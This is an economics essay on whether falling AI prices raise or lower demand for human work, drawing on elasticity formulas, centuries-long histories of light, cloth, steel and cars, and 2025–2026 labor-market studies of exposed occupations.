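When only token prices fall, the cross-price formula connects tokens to hours. If η is the token elasticity of a whole industry and s_M is the share of its costs that goes to machine cognition, then by the same reasoning as for labor, η = s_M ε + (1 − s_M)σ. This is a weighted average of ε, customers' response to price, and σ, firms' readiness to replace other inputs with AI. Hours rise only if ε is greater than σ, or equivalently, greater than η.

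Suppose that tokens make up 10% of an industry's costs, its token elasticity is 1.1 and the price of tokens falls by 10%. If ε is 0.8, hours fall by about 0.3%. If ε is 2, they rise by about 1%. For any given ε, a higher token elasticity is worse for workers, because it means firms are replacing more of their work with AI. People usually interpret rapid growth in token use the opposite way.

No marketplace study provides the η that this calculation needs. Programming accounts for about half of the classified tokens on OpenRouter and legal work for about 1%, so the estimates are of little use for law firms. They also combine switching between AI models with switching from people to AI, and only switching from people to AI directly affects hours worked.

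*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that businesses' token use is steady from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at weekends, just as their card spending does. This is a small clue that people still direct most of what AI does at work. But it does not show whether firms need fewer people to do the directing, because a team of five and a team of ten would both produce the same pattern.

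## Long histories of cheap light, cloth and steel

The studies of gasoline and AI tokens mostly measure responses to modest price changes, or to discounts that lasted a few weeks. The price of AI as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Over a fall that large, a small error in ε leads to a large error in predicted use. If the price of a service falls a hundredfold and ε stays constant, use grows about 40-fold with an ε of 0.8 and about 250-fold with an ε of 1.2. A few older products became that much cheaper while people were keeping records, so economists can check whether ε stays constant over such large price falls.

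### Three centuries of lighting in Britain

Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, reconstructed the price and use of artificial light in Britain from 1711 to 2008. Candle prices came from the records of institutions such as Eton, several Oxford and Cambridge colleges and the Navy, and later prices came from gas companies and government statistics. They estimated how much of each fuel people burned for light, then used the efficiency of the lamps of the time to convert it into lumen-hours, a measure of the amount of light. This gave them a price for light itself, which falls when fuel gets cheaper or lamps improve. The equivalent for AI would be the price of a reviewed contract instead of the price of a token.

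| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (£ of 2000) | Income per person (£ of 2000) | Lumen-hours per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1,750 | 1,100 |
| 1900 | 250 | 3,200 | 255,000 |
| 2000 | 2.50 | 17,000 | 13 million |

In 1800 the average person used as much light each night as one wax candle gives in about a quarter of an hour. In 2000 the average person used as much as two 60-watt bulbs burning day and night. The price of light fell 32-fold in the nineteenth century, and use per person rose about 230-fold. In the twentieth century the price fell 100-fold but use per person rose only about 50-fold, even though incomes grew much faster than in the nineteenth.

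To separate the effect of prices from that of incomes, Fouquet and Pearson estimated price and income elasticities for every 50-year period from 1715–1765 to 1958–2008. Their estimate for a given year is the average over all the periods that include it.

| Decade | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1860s | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1890s | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1900s | 0.9 | 2.8 |
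| 1950s | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2000s | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Interpreted as direct rebound, these price elasticities imply that better lamps increased the energy used for lighting until about 1900. Since 1910, the implied rebound has been between 40% and 80%. With exact knowledge of prices and incomes over the next hundred years, a forecaster using the elasticities of the 1890s would have predicted that light per person would rise about 150,000-fold.

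The price elasticity also rose before it fell. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that a little light only helped people finish their chores, while plentiful gas and kerosene light let them work, study and socialize at night. An early elasticity can therefore understate later ones as well as overstate them. Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, found a similar rise and fall in income elasticities for British energy services more generally.

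The pattern is more certain than the exact figures. Fouquet and Pearson found large negative income elasticities for some periods around 1850–1870, which they could not explain and left out, and they concede that their elasticities may be artefacts of the method. The raw totals show a similar pattern, however. If both elasticities had always been 1, as other researchers had proposed, use per person would have grown less than 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. The errors in these two estimates partly cancel, so assuming elasticities of 1 overestimates total growth over the two centuries by a factor of less than three.

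### The shrinking rebound in driving

Elasticities can also shrink while people still want more of a service. Small and Van Dender (2005), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, studied driving in US states from 1966 to 2001. Their model estimates driving, car ownership and fuel economy together because drivers choose their own fuel economy. The long-run rebound averaged 22.2% over the period, but only 10.7% at the incomes and fuel prices of 1997–2001.

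Their explanation is that a trip's cost includes the driver's time as well as fuel. That time becomes more valuable as pay rises, so cheaper fuel makes less difference to the total. Similarly, the time clients spend reading legal advice would matter more as fees fell. To check that the rebound had declined, Small and Van Dender estimated a constant rebound separately for three 12-year periods. It was 18% for 1966–1977, 20% for 1978–1989 and 8% for 1990–2001. The rebound shrank in one step, whereas their main model implies a steady decline from 32% to 10%.

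In *Rebound 2007*, Greene tested the same idea with national data up to 2007 and got similar results. In *The Rebound Effect for Automobile Travel*, Hymel and Small (2014) extended the state data to 2009 and again found that the rebound declines with income. But the rebound was about 2.5 percentage points higher in 2003–2009 than the earlier pattern implied, and they attribute about half of the difference to media attention and volatile prices. Drivers also responded much more when gasoline prices were rising than when they were falling. If buyers of AI behave the same way, an elasticity estimated from price increases would overstate their response to cheaper AI.

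### Jobs in cotton, steel and cars

In 1958 more than 300,000 production workers made woven cloth in the United States and more than 500,000 made steel. By 2011 those numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, points out that employment in both industries had earlier grown for decades while productivity was rising rapidly. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but Americans' use of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed more than three times as many hours of work.

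The reversal from job growth to job loss came at different times in different manufacturing industries. Growth took off with the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913, and employment in car making peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles. Bessen, in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, measured output in yards of cloth, tons of steel and numbers of vehicles. He found that productivity in cotton textiles grew steadily, by about 3% a year, through both the rise and the fall in jobs, so faster automation does not explain the reversal.

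Bessen explains the reversal by a change in customers' response to price. In the model, labor is the only cost and a worker produces A units an hour. Demand at price p is D(p), so the hours of labor needed are

L = D(p)/A

This is the industry formula with a labor share of 1, so each 1% rise in A changes hours by ε − 1 percent. Bessen estimated ε at the start and end of each industry's data.

| Industry | Early ε | Late ε |
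|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The data end earlier for cloth and steel because Americans began to import large amounts of both inside finished clothes and machinery.

Bessen calls these estimates "very rough". They come from fitting a curve that has to level off as the price falls, so a low final elasticity is partly built in. The predictions of employment match the record closely over long periods, but they cover the same years that Bessen used to fit the curve, so he has explained the reversal without predicting one in advance. The evidence that the elasticity changed at all is stronger, because in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* Bessen tested a constant elasticity against each industry's data and rejected it for all three.

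### Why elastic demand becomes inelastic

Bessen takes the demand model from Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people value the same good differently in different uses. A first set of clothes is worth a lot to its owner, while cotton curtains are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. Customers buy the good for every use that is worth more to them than its price.

Suppose a town's businesses have 1,000 contracts they could send for review. The value of a review rises evenly from nothing for the least important contract to $1,000 for the most important. A lawyer costs $100 an hour, and there are no other costs.

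| Price of a review | Hours per review | Reviews | Total hours | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | 9 | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| $500 | 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| $250 | 2.5 | 750 | 1,875 | 0.33 |
| $100 | 1 | 900 | 900 | 0.11 |
| $10 | 0.1 | 990 | 99 | 0.01 |

As the price falls from $900 to $500, reviews increase fivefold and total hours nearly triple. When the price then falls to $100, each review takes a fifth as long but clients order only 80% more reviews, so total hours return to 900.

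In this example, demand becomes less elastic as the price falls, even though nobody's tastes change. At $900, a 1% price cut ($9) raises demand from 100 reviews to 109, or 9%. At $100, a 1% cut ($1) raises it from 900 to 901, or about 0.1%. Bessen proves that demand shifts from elastic to inelastic in the same way for several common distributions of value, including the normal and lognormal.

The proof depends on the number of uses being limited. If cheaper reviews kept opening up more uses of lower value, ε might never fall. If ε stayed at 1.2, cutting the price from $900 to $10 would raise orders from 100 to about 22,000 and total hours from 900 to about 2,200, instead of reducing hours to 99. While reviews still cost $900, a researcher can't easily tell which case applies, because nobody is yet buying the reviews that are worth only $10.

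### Large price falls in an energy model

Energy researchers face the same difficulty when a new product saves most of the energy at once, as an LED lamp does. Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025), in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I*, object that earlier frameworks used constant price elasticities, which are good approximations only for small changes. They model a household that divides its money between an energy service and all other goods, with a constant elasticity of substitution σ between the two. If s is the share of spending that goes to the service, the price elasticity in such a model is

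ε = (1 − s)σ + s

It changes as s changes, so the model can follow a large price fall.

Heun and colleagues calculate the household's response in two steps. The substitution effect is how much more of the service the household would use at the new price if it lost enough income to be no better off than before. The income effect comes from then letting it spend the money that is left. In the standard version, the household spends that money in the same proportions as the rest of its budget. In the limiting case they describe for satiated demand, it spends all of it on other goods. The income effect then adds nothing to direct rebound, but producing the other goods uses energy, which counts as indirect rebound.

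*Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part II* finds total rebounds of 56.2% for a car and 67.0% for a lamp in the standard version of its analysis. Both figures depend on assuming that each dollar a household saves leads to $3 of growth elsewhere in the economy. Heun (2025) summarizes *Part II* and adds that the lamp's rebound can reach 127.9% if many households switch to it and energy becomes cheaper as a result. The rebound in a resource can therefore be large even when demand for the service is satiated, because the savings are spent elsewhere.

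This method would not have predicted the fall in textile jobs. In the formula, ε always lies between σ and 1, so demand that starts elastic never becomes inelastic, however cheap the service gets. For a service that takes up 1% of spending, ε hardly changes. If σ is 0.4, for example, ε falls from 0.406 to 0.4 as the price falls toward zero. Bessen's distribution of values is a better starting point for a service that customers may eventually have enough of.

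### How soon clients could have enough

Bessen expected elasticities to change slowly and limited the argument about AI to the next ten or twenty years. But cotton cloth took about two centuries to become a thousand times cheaper. In the model, satiation depends on how far the price has fallen, so a service that got cheaper as quickly as tokens have could go through the whole rise and fall in jobs within a few years. Satiation would come later for services that still need a person to check the work, because they will get cheaper much more slowly.

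Some cognitive services may reach that point sooner than cloth did because clients need only a fixed amount of them, such as one tax return a year. Others may take longer. British demand for light still had a price elasticity of about 0.6 after a 3,000-fold fall in price, while Bessen's estimate for cloth was 0.02 after a roughly 1,000-fold fall. Part of that gap probably comes from the methods, because only Bessen's demand curve is built to level off.

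New uses could also raise ε again. Bessen notes that people who predicted technological unemployment in the past reliably failed to anticipate major new sources of demand. In one of Bessen's examples, the number of paralegals rose while the market boomed for software that searches through documents in lawsuits.

### Which occupations technology favored

An industry total can hide gains in some occupations and losses in others. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (*Technology and Labor Markets*, 2025) compared the text of US patents with descriptions of the tasks in each census occupation, decade by decade since 1850. They counted a task as exposed to a technology if the patent's text was unusually similar to the task's description. A language model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers could check them against official ones only from about 1940 onward.

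Employment later fell in occupations whose tasks were, on average, more exposed to technology, relative to other occupations. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those with exposure concentrated in fewer tasks did better, because workers could shift their effort to their other tasks. This supports the idea that partial automation can make the remaining work more valuable. Over the twentieth century as a whole, technology raised demand for occupations with more education, higher pay and a larger share of women.

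Exposure in manual tasks was associated with job losses throughout. Exposure in cognitive tasks was associated with job gains until the 1960s and with losses afterward, as computers and software spread. Interpersonal tasks showed no consistent link. Schmidt and colleagues expect AI to partly reverse the twentieth-century pattern and favor occupations with less education, lower pay and more men. Their forecast assumes AI will replace cognitive tasks that need little experience, much as machines replaced manual ones. Their data cover only the growth of occupations relative to one another, so they don't show whether total demand for human work rose or fell.

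### A rising σ

The change after the 1960s suggests that σ between machines and mental work can change. In the model used by Schmidt and colleagues, a technology that affects all of an occupation's tasks equally reduces demand for its workers if machines can replace them more easily than firms can switch toward the occupation's cheaper output, that is, if σ is greater than ε.

Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, model a σ that rises as AI improves. Customers divide a fixed budget between a service made by people and the same service made by AI. If p is the price of the AI version relative to the human one, the share of spending that goes to AI is

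1 / (1 + p^(σ − 1))

The rest goes to people, as in these examples.

| σ | Human share if AI costs a tenth as much | Human share if AI costs a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 91% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% |

Cheaper AI leaves customers with more money to spend on human work when σ is below 1, and takes spending away from human work when σ is above 1. The threshold is 1 because the budget is fixed, which amounts to assuming an ε of 1.

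Narayanan and Pace assume that σ grows with the logarithm of computing power, as AI performance roughly does. With the values they suggest, σ starts at zero and rises by about 0.05 a year, reaching 1 after 20 years. They present these values as tentative, expect them to differ among tasks, and do not test them against data on jobs. They also hold the price of human work constant, although people competing with AI might accept lower pay. They use "Jevons' paradox" to mean the stage at which cheaper AI raises AI's revenue, which in their model happens only once σ is above 1. Customers then spend less on people, the opposite of what optimists about jobs expect from the paradox.

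Hours rise only while ε is greater than σ, so satiation, which lowers ε, and better AI, which raises σ, would both work against employment. If an industry has an ε of 1.5 and a σ of 0.5 today, and ε falls by 0.1 a year while σ rises by 0.05, the two become equal in less than seven years, and employment peaks then.

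## Evidence from occupations that use AI

Occupations that already use AI offer the closest thing to a direct test of rebound in human cognitive labor. A complete test would track the price of one service, such as contract review, the amount customers bought and the hours people worked on it, before and after AI made it cheaper. Economists have mostly tracked only the workers, because payroll companies and résumé databases keep good records of them, while few sources record how many contracts are reviewed.

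Many of these studies rely on exposure scores rather than observing whether a worker uses AI. The best-known scores come from a 2023 OpenAI paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, which defined a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Exposure is therefore closer to a potential time saving than to an actual one. According to the magazine The Argument, the paper's headline finding was that 80% of jobs could have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

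### Firms that adopted AI before ChatGPT

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured how individual firms used AI between 2010 and 2023. They used a language model to search résumés for employees who were applying AI and to identify what each application did. They then compared the applications with official descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. An accountant at a firm that had automated invoicing could therefore have a different score from one at a firm that had not.

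Like Schmidt and colleagues' work on patents, the study separated the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI from the dispersion of that exposure, which is high when AI strongly affects a few tasks and does not affect the rest. A customer service chatbot affects most of what an agent does, so it raises the average. Software that files expense reports affects a small part of many jobs, so it mainly raises the dispersion.

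Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more productive, and they might have grown without it. Hampole and colleagues therefore used hiring networks as an instrument. If United Health often recruits from Target, and Target hires many AI developers, some of them will probably end up at United Health whether or not it particularly needs AI. Growth in AI staff at the firms a company usually recruits from therefore predicts the company's own adoption.

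With this method, an increase of one standard deviation in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14%, while the same increase in the dispersion of exposure raised it by 8%. Taking both effects together, highly exposed occupations lost about 3.5% of their employment relative to the least exposed occupations in the same firm. Skills related to a newly exposed task also made up a smaller part of the requirements in job advertisements.

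Firms that used AI grew faster, and exposed occupations are more common in those firms. This growth reversed the loss, and the most exposed occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. Food preparation workers lost share even though AI hardly affected their tasks, because their employers did not use AI and grew more slowly.

In rebound terms, the 14% fall is displacement, and the firms' growth includes the extra sales that could make up for it. But Hampole and colleagues observe headcounts and the sales revenue of listed companies, not hours, prices or units sold, so their data can't be used to tell whether customers bought more because the product had become cheaper. An AI-using firm may also grow by taking customers from its competitors, as the token sellers on OpenRouter do. That growth would disappear once every firm in the industry used AI, and the offset would shrink.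 The data also end before most firms had adopted generative AI.

### Spending on freelancers and on AI

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied thousands of businesses that pay their bills through Ramp. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of their spending that went to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that had paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

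Stevens tested whether AI had replaced freelancers by comparing businesses that had relied on them heavily before ChatGPT with businesses that had relied on them little. By late 2025, the heaviest users of freelancers had reduced freelancers' share of their spending by 15 percentage points relative to the lightest users, and had increased AI's share by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they stopped spending on freelancers, while businesses with the next-highest reliance on freelancers spent 30 cents more.

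These figures measure spending (price times quantity), so they are not elasticities, but they can stand in for the machine's cost relative to the labor it replaces, which is an input to the example of a ten-task service. If AI takes over four of the tasks and labor was the only cost, hours recover only if ε is above 1.04 when the machine costs 3 cents per dollar of labor it replaces, and above 1.56 when it costs 30 cents. In an industry with an ε of 1.2, hours would therefore recover at the lower machine cost but not at the higher one.

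Both estimates may be misleading. Stevens notes that the heaviest users were already spending unusually much on freelancers in late 2021, before ChatGPT. Some were probably in the middle of a large project when Stevens sorted the businesses into groups, so their spending would have fallen even without AI. Businesses may also have hired some freelancers as employees or paid engineers to set up the AI tools, and the figures include neither. Stevens does not conclude that AI lowers total demand for labor.

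### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The data include headcount and base pay, but not hours, what the employers sold or at what price. The study's main measure of AI is an exposure score.

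| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| Most exposed fifth of occupations, all ages | +4% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August 2026 summary, reports that the gap was 15% a year earlier. The 13% in the first version of the paper was calculated differently, so the gap has widened by less than comparing the headlines suggests.

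The 19% is a difference between two groups, not the share of young people's jobs that AI destroyed. For every 1,000 young workers in November 2022, the ADP data had 570 in more exposed occupations and 430 in less exposed ones. By June 2026 these numbers had become about 507 and 473, for a total of 980. If employment had instead fallen by 2% in both groups, they would have been 559 and 421. The gap could come from 52 people taking jobs in less exposed occupations instead of more exposed ones, which would not change total employment. It could also come from a real loss of jobs, because employment grew in older groups but not among young workers overall. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

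The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. Exposed young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them (automation). It was flat or rising where they mostly use Claude to help with their own work. In a regression that included both kinds of use, one standard deviation more automation went with about 10% lower employment among the youngest workers, and the effect shrank with age.

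Base pay barely changed, which makes these figures somewhat easier to interpret. If pay had fallen, headcount alone would have understated the fall in demand. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues have no data on bonuses or shares, and software companies pay a lot in both.

Critics have questioned how much of the gap AI caused, and the revised paper contains some of the best evidence for their doubts. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference was 9 points when comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A weak job market for graduates could produce much of the gap without AI, although AI could also be why the market is weak. Unemployment among recent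 graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR.

The exposed and less exposed occupations also followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap between them is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and that it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

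Other researchers have found smaller effects. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, used five exposure scores to compare unemployment among workers more and less exposed to AI. They found no detectable difference with three scores and a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points with the other two, according to the Noahpinion blog post *AI and jobs, again*. In Denmark, effects on earnings and employment are below 1%, according to *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues.

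### Total employment in late 2026

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (September 2026) gave the most optimistic estimate, that AI had created about a million American jobs, compared with about 200,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI since mid-2023.

Many of those million jobs have little to do with rebound. Five industries that build and equip data centers employed about 320,000 more people than broader trends would suggest. Their electricians and technicians help produce machine cognition, as miners helped produce steam power by digging coal. Others are new jobs such as AI engineer and data annotator. Some of the people in them would otherwise have had other professional jobs, so the count overstates the net gain. Comparing the count with layoffs also misses some of the losses if employers mostly adjust by hiring fewer people, as the payroll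 data suggest.

Only the article's third source of jobs, customers buying more professional services as they become cheaper, would count as rebound. The evidence for it consists of employment figures for a few occupations. Between 2023 and 2025, employment rose by about 11% among paralegals and 6% among market research analysts, compared with about 2.5% nationally. But since January 2023, employment has fallen by about 10% among customer service workers and 15% among secretaries and administrative assistants.

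Official totals show no collapse in US employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that 163.6 million Americans had jobs in October and the unemployment rate was 4.1%. Private employers used 1.3% more hours of labor than a year earlier. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs since October 2025.

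The November figures were weaker, with employers cutting 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals. The November loss is too small to be statistically significant, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' threshold for a monthly change is about 122,000 jobs.

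Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0% because many people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who thinks employers want more workers but cannot find them. But hourly pay rose only 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, which is unusual when employers compete for scarce workers. Total hours can stagnate because employers want less labor or because fewer people offer it, so even a perfect count of hours would not measure demand.

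### Software engineers

Software development should be the best place to look for rebound, because AI is most capable there and employers adopted it quickly. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that demand for engineers has held up and that stories of mass layoffs caused by AI are mostly "AI washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons.

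The payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs, its chief executive said none of the cuts had to do with AI. The Economist nevertheless lists Block and Intuit among the firms replacing people with bots, so the count of AI layoffs depends on whose explanation one accepts.

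Surveys and legal filings also suggest that companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using. New York requires employers that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was involved. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may have reasons not to tick the box, but the same survey evidence shows that many willingly mention AI to investors.

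Narayanan and Kapoor explain the stability of demand with what they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and turn it into a product that works for its users. AI speeds up the coding, but people still do most of the deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models alone will not change this.

The sandwich argument concerns σ and implies that employers will keep needing some human hours for each program. Total hours also depend on ε. If writing code takes up 40% of the job and AI takes it over, sales have to grow by two-thirds to keep total human hours the same, as in the ten-task service.

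Headcounts suggest that employment has grown in some occupations that use AI. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. The Economist estimates that engineers, developers, mathematicians and data scientists have together gained about 730,000 more jobs since 2022 than the growth of professional work would predict.

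If each developer also produces more than before, the amount of software must have grown faster than the number of developers. But this does not show that customers responded to a lower price. Companies have spent enormous sums on AI and need developers to build AI products and connect them to older systems. That demand would exist even if AI wrote no code. To measure ε, a researcher would have to separate this demand from demand for ordinary software that became cheaper to write.

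Evidence from the second half of 2026 is less favorable to engineers. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based on data on job changes and on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies. Demand for product managers, who decide what to build, was doing better, and demand for designers was at a record low. The strong demand for product managers fits the idea that deciding what to build has become the bottleneck. It also suggests that the extra hours of work may go to a different occupation from the one whose work got cheaper.

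Junior engineers have done worse than senior ones. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software job listings had risen by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen by 20%. Listings are a poor measure of demand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that generative AI leads employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them.

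A total for the occupation can therefore hide a rebound above 100% for experienced engineers and a large loss for beginners. If employers stop training beginners, they may have too few experienced engineers in ten years, and those engineers' wages would rise. Forecasts from the fixed-wage formulas leave out this delayed effect.

### Paralegals and translators

Law and translation both produce text, but their workers have fared very differently. Paralegal employment grew about 8% more than employment in general, which looks like the strongest evidence for the optimists. If AI caused all of that extra growth, clients would have to respond strongly to price. Assuming that AI made paralegals 15% more productive, that labor makes up 60% of costs and that σ is 0.5, the industry formula gives an R of about 1.57 and a price response, ε, of about 2.3.

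An ε of 2.3 would mean that a 10% price cut raises sales by more than a quarter. Legal services may be that elastic, since many people and small businesses go without a lawyer because of the cost. But the calculation assumes that law firms passed the savings on to clients, and no one has shown that they did. Firms might also have given paralegals work that junior lawyers used to do, now that AI can help with the harder parts. A rise in the number of paralegals therefore does not rule out a fall in total hours of legal work.

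Fortune (2026) objected to Slok that the Jevons paradox needs new demand, like the demand for coal that steam engines created. For lawyers, the equivalent would be work that clients did not buy at the old price, such as reviews of small contracts that clients used to sign unread. Law firms could measure rebound in the service directly by counting these reviews in their own records.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelance platforms for skills that AI can easily replace, including writing and translation, has fallen by 20–50%, while demand for AI-related skills has grown. A translated page is often a complete product, so a customer who accepts the machine's version may have no work left for a person.

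The fall in freelance work is consistent with both inelastic and elastic demand for translation. Suppose that freelancers' work fell by 30%. Customers might want the same number of pages as before and have a machine translate 30% of them, or they might want ten times as many pages and have a machine translate 93%. People translate 70% as many pages as before in both cases, so a researcher with data only on freelancers' work cannot tell them apart, even though ε is close to zero in the first and large in the second. The platforms also cover only one part of the market. Legal and medical translation, where errors can have serious consequences, may behave more like contract review.

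### The elasticities that economists need

None of these studies estimates ε for legal work, accounting, tutoring, translation or software. The table shows how far each source is from doing so.

| Source | What it observes about AI | What it observes about people | Price of the service | Amount of the service sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampole and colleagues | Applications that each firm uses | Headcount, job advertisements | No | No, only firms' revenue |
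| Stevens | Spending on two AI companies | Spending on freelancers | No | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Exposure scores, use of Claude | Headcount, base pay | No | No |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Nothing | Hours, headcount, pay by industry | No | No |

According to The Argument, the Chicago economist Alex Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to gather economic data much faster than governments do now. Estimates of ε for individual services would be among its most valuable results, because the rule Imas and Shukla use to predict hiring or displacement depends on ε.

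Current federal data would not provide the figures needed to estimate rebound. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) finds that federal surveys often ask firms only whether they use AI and do not connect the answers to what happens to the firms' workers. The government's monthly survey of job openings covers 7,000–8,000 employers and does not break down hires by occupation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes expanding the wage records that employers file with the states. Better wage records would help show which workers gained and lost, but they would still leave out prices and sales.

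A dataset that could measure rebound would need, for each service:

- the price of a finished unit, such as one tax return or one reviewed contract, with some measure of its quality
- the number of units that customers get from all sources, including those they now produce themselves with AI
- the hours that people worked on the service, by occupation and experience, including freelancers' hours
- wages, spending on AI and other costs, which give the cost shares s and s_M
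- a reason for the change in price that has nothing to do with demand, and several years of records before and after it

The first two items give ε. The change in hours per unit as AI becomes cheaper relative to labor gives σ. With the cost shares, ε and σ are enough to apply both the formula for more productive workers and the formula for cheaper machines.

The reason for a price change is the hardest item to establish, but an experiment could supply it. If an accounting software company gave an AI tool to randomly chosen accountants, they might cut the price of a tax return by 10% and file 6% more returns, for an apparent elasticity of about 0.55. But most people file one return a year, so many of the extra customers would probably have come from accountants without the tool. If the company instead gave the tool to every accountant in randomly chosen cities, prices might fall by the same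 10% and returns rise by only 2%, for an elasticity of about 0.2. This second figure would help forecast how many accountants the industry will need, while the first would help an individual accountant decide whether to buy the tool.

Researchers could do part of this work with existing records. Law firms that charge fixed fees know the price and number of each kind of job, and they record the hours in timesheets. Software companies record how many features they finish and who worked on them, but programs they write for their own use have no price, so researchers would have to use the cost instead. Firms have little reason to share such records, which is one argument for a publicly funded effort.

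### Why exposure cannot stand in for rebound

Exposure scores are available for almost every occupation. But different scores give different results, as researchers at Brookings note, and the most exposed occupations may change as AI improves. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the scores measure whether AI could do a task, not the costs, laws and habits that determine whether an employer will let it. Even a perfectly accurate score would not measure the potential saving, which is part of the definition of rebound.

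In the ADP data, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by 4% while total employment grew by 6%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 1.9% lower than if it had grown at the average rate. This shortfall is not necessarily the actual saving in labor, and a rebound calculated as if it were would depend on how much more productive AI made the workers.

| Assumed gain in output per worker | Potential saving | Shortfall in employment | Apparent rebound |
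|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 79% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 89% |

Field experiments find productivity gains of 15–30%, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, but only for workers who use the tools, and mostly on simple tasks chosen by researchers. The average gain across a whole occupation could be any value in the table. The shortfall is also uncertain, because the exposed occupations might have grown faster or slower than average without AI.

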